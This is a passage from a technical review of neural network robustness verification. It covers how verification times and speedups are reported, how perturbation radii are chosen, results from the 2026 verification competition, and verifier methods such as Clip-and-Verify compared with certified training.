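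Papers differ in how they treat timeouts when reporting verification times. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a timeout as the full 150 seconds, while Zhou and colleagues average only over the queries that end in a proof. On a benchmark of 30 queries, Zhou and colleagues' method raised the number of proofs from 25 to 27 and the mean time from 32 to 46 seconds. The extra proofs may well have caused the increase, since queries left unproved before were not included in the earlier mean.

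Total time can also fall without any query becoming easier. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained classifiers to predict during a run whether it would time out. The classifiers use figures such as the number of unstable neurons, the current bounds and the share of branches already proved. Stopping runs early when the classifiers predicted a timeout cut total running time by 64% on average, and the verifiers still solved about as many queries as before.

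The median runtime is safer than the mean because it is exact as long as fewer than half of the queries time out. A curve showing how many queries the verifier has decided after 1, 10 or 100 seconds requires no assumption about timeouts.

Reported speedups also depend on whether the measured time includes the verifier's startup. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues measured startup times between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds, and α,β-CROWN took 5.6 seconds. If training cuts α,β-CROWN's search from 10 seconds to 1, the speedup is 10 times without startup but only 2.4 times with it. Counting subproblems avoids this issue but doesn't account for the time each one takes. On networks for computer systems, Zhou and colleagues' strongest setting halved the number of subproblems but took 1.8 times as long.

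### Easy counterexamples and useless networks

A verifier usually tries an attack before it searches, so a query with an obvious counterexample ends almost immediately. For example, suppose one network is robust on ten images, and each proof takes 60 seconds. A second network has counterexamples near eight of the images, which the attack finds in 1 second each, and the other two proofs still take 60 seconds. The second network's mean verification time is 12.8 seconds, so it looks almost five times faster to verify even though no proof got faster.

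Results from the 2026 competition confirm that counterexamples are usually easier to find than proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds, with no branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but only 27% as many proofs (544 against 1,982). One benchmark of sentence classifiers accounts for 662 of the counterexamples. Without it, the percentages fall to 66% and 24%.

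A network can be fast to verify but a poor classifier. In the extreme case, a network that labels every digit "3" has no unstable neurons, and a verifier can instantly prove it robust on every image, even though it misclassifies about 90% of them. A nearly linear network needs few splits but can't do much more than a linear classifier. Both problems show up in verified accuracy, but not in the mean verification time or the number of solved queries.

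Most of the training methods have a weight that trades accuracy for verification speed, so raising it can produce almost any speedup. A fair comparison requires training each method at several weights and comparing networks with the same standard accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did for NBC. The networks should also have the same accuracy under attack. Otherwise, one may be faster to verify only because it has more counterexamples.

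### Why the radius has to match

Xu and colleagues avoided very small and very large radii because those give easy queries. They had found that verifiers solved 1,156 of the 1,288 queries in the 2022 competition within 30 seconds. Rough bounds or an attack settled nearly all of those 1,156, so these queries hardly tested the search that stable neurons are supposed to shorten.

Xu and colleagues looked for harder queries by running three verifiers on 50 images at a range of radii. As the radius grew, the verifiers found fewer proofs and more counterexamples, and the running time was longest at intermediate radii. They chose radii near the point where the numbers of proofs and counterexamples were equal, which was about 0.018 for MN-BaB on the two-layer MNIST network.

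This makes the test harder but doesn't fully solve the problem, because training that changes a network's robustness also moves its crossing point. A radius that is hardest for the control may then be easy for the new network. Testing several radii on both sides of the crossing point would show whether the speedup persists, since it can vary a lot with the radius, as it did for RS loss on MNIST.

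### What a fair report would include

The control should differ from the new network only in the method under test. For both networks, a reader needs at least:

- standard accuracy, and accuracy under a named attack
- the radius and norm, the number of images, the time limit, the verifier's version and the hardware
- separate counts of proofs, counterexamples and undecided queries
- separate median times for proofs and counterexamples, including the time to compute bounds and build the problem
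- the training time, and the spread over several training runs

If any queries time out on the control network but none do on the new network, the measured speedup in mean time is only a lower bound.

### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The annual competition gives every tool the same queries on hardware of equal cost. The organisers stopped awarding points for speed in 2025, according to that year's report by Kaulen and colleagues, so the scores measure only how many queries a tool decides within the time limits. These limits are short, at about 100 seconds per query in the larger image benchmarks.

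α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the 24 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Size of networks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 300 ReLUs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
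| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Lyapunov-stable control | 275 parameters | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Fully connected classifiers | 7 layers of 250 ReLUs | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 3.6 million parameters | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
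| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers with certified training | 7-layer convolutional | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Verifiers have clearly become faster on the collision-avoidance networks. In 2017, Reluplex took hours on some of these queries and never finished others. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 queries within two minutes each, though some of the gain came from using graphics processors.

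A network's size is again a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property tested on a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allow only one pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the queries about transformers a thousand times smaller. No tool proved any of the binarized traffic-sign classifiers robust. Those networks lack the sparse weights and low thresholds that Jia and Rinard trained for, and none of the leading tools is a SAT solver built to handle counting constraints.

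The percentages don't apply to whole test sets, because the proposers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks removed images that a simple bound could prove. They also removed transformer images that an attack could break, which makes false proofs hard to catch. The tool ACT returned "proved" for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers recorded ten incorrect results for ACT on other benchmarks.

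### Verifiers that find stability during the search

Splits made during a verifier's search can stabilise neurons that training left unstable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* added a step to the verifier NeuralSAT that looks for these neurons. In the paper's small example, the first bounds on one neuron are (−0.16, 0.9). A linear program tightens them to (0, 0.9), so the neuron is always on and never needs a split. Together with parallel search and restarts, this step let NeuralSAT solve 12 times as many problems as before. That figure combines the effects of all the changes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from stability.

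Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues built into α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. The earlier example, y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), shows how. One valid lower bound is

y ≥ 0.1 + (x + 0.5) − (x + 1)/2 = 0.1 + 0.5x.

This line is positive for every x above −0.2, so the verifier clips the region to the inputs that still need checking, from −1 to −0.2. On that interval ReLU(x) is always zero, so y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5), which is at least 0.1, and the proof is finished without a split.

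In large networks, the method either shrinks the input box and updates all the bounds, or applies the constraints directly to the bounds of selected neurons. On the Lyapunov benchmark, applying the constraints directly cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5 million, but cut the time by only 27%. On the collision-avoidance networks, shrinking the box was faster, cutting the total time from 281 to about 150 seconds.

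### Do better verifiers make special training unnecessary?

Verifiers have little room left to improve on some small networks. The next table shows Zhou and colleagues' results for three generations of α,β-CROWN's search: β-CROWN (2021), BICCOS (2024), which adds further linear constraints, and BICCOS with Clip-and-Verify (2025). Each figure is the percentage of inputs proved robust. The first three networks were trained adversarially. The perturbation radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

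| Benchmark | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 45.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 47.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 59.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 67.5 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

On the first two networks, stabilising neurons could raise the share of proofs by at most 1.5 percentage points unless it also made the networks more robust, though it could still save time. The possible increase is larger on the other three networks.

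Chiu and colleagues come closest to testing both kinds of network. They study perturbations of bounded Euclidean length, which form a ball. A layer's weights turn the ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which α-CROWN encloses in a box. Their earlier verifier, SDP-CROWN, used an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, which fits well only if training has kept the network's Lipschitz constant small. Their new method keeps the tilted shape. The table shows the percentage of images proved robust within 150 seconds.

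| Network and radius | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method with branching | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, regularised, 0.3 | 0 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10, regularised, 24/255 | 20.0 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 55.5 |
| MNIST, unregularised, 0.25 | 2.5 | 33.0 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, unregularised, 32/255 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 49.0 | 63.5 |

SDP-CROWN brought the unregularised MNIST network within 2 points of its upper bound, so much of the earlier difficulty that made regularised training seem essential came from the verifier. The unregularised CIFAR-10 network remains harder to verify, with a gap of 14.5 points and a mean time of 49 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the regularised one. The networks and radii differ, so this isn't a matched comparison. The β-CROWN column also shows that special training doesn't help much if the verifier can't exploit it.

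The control networks in the competition show the same dependence. Shi and colleagues' CT-BaB method produced the Lyapunov benchmark. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of its true properties, and no other tool proved any.

Verifiers haven't replaced special training for larger and more accurate classifiers. Even in 2026, a branch-and-bound verifier could prove almost no images robust for De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Certified training helps greatly there, but verification is still a bottleneck. Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, on which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries and left 5% undecided. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it timed out on 6.6% of images for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider one. The wider network had higher standard accuracy (85.4% against 83.5%) but lower verified accuracy (60.3% against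 66.0%). It could still be the more robust of the two if enough of its timed-out images are robust, so the verifier couldn't settle which network is more robust.
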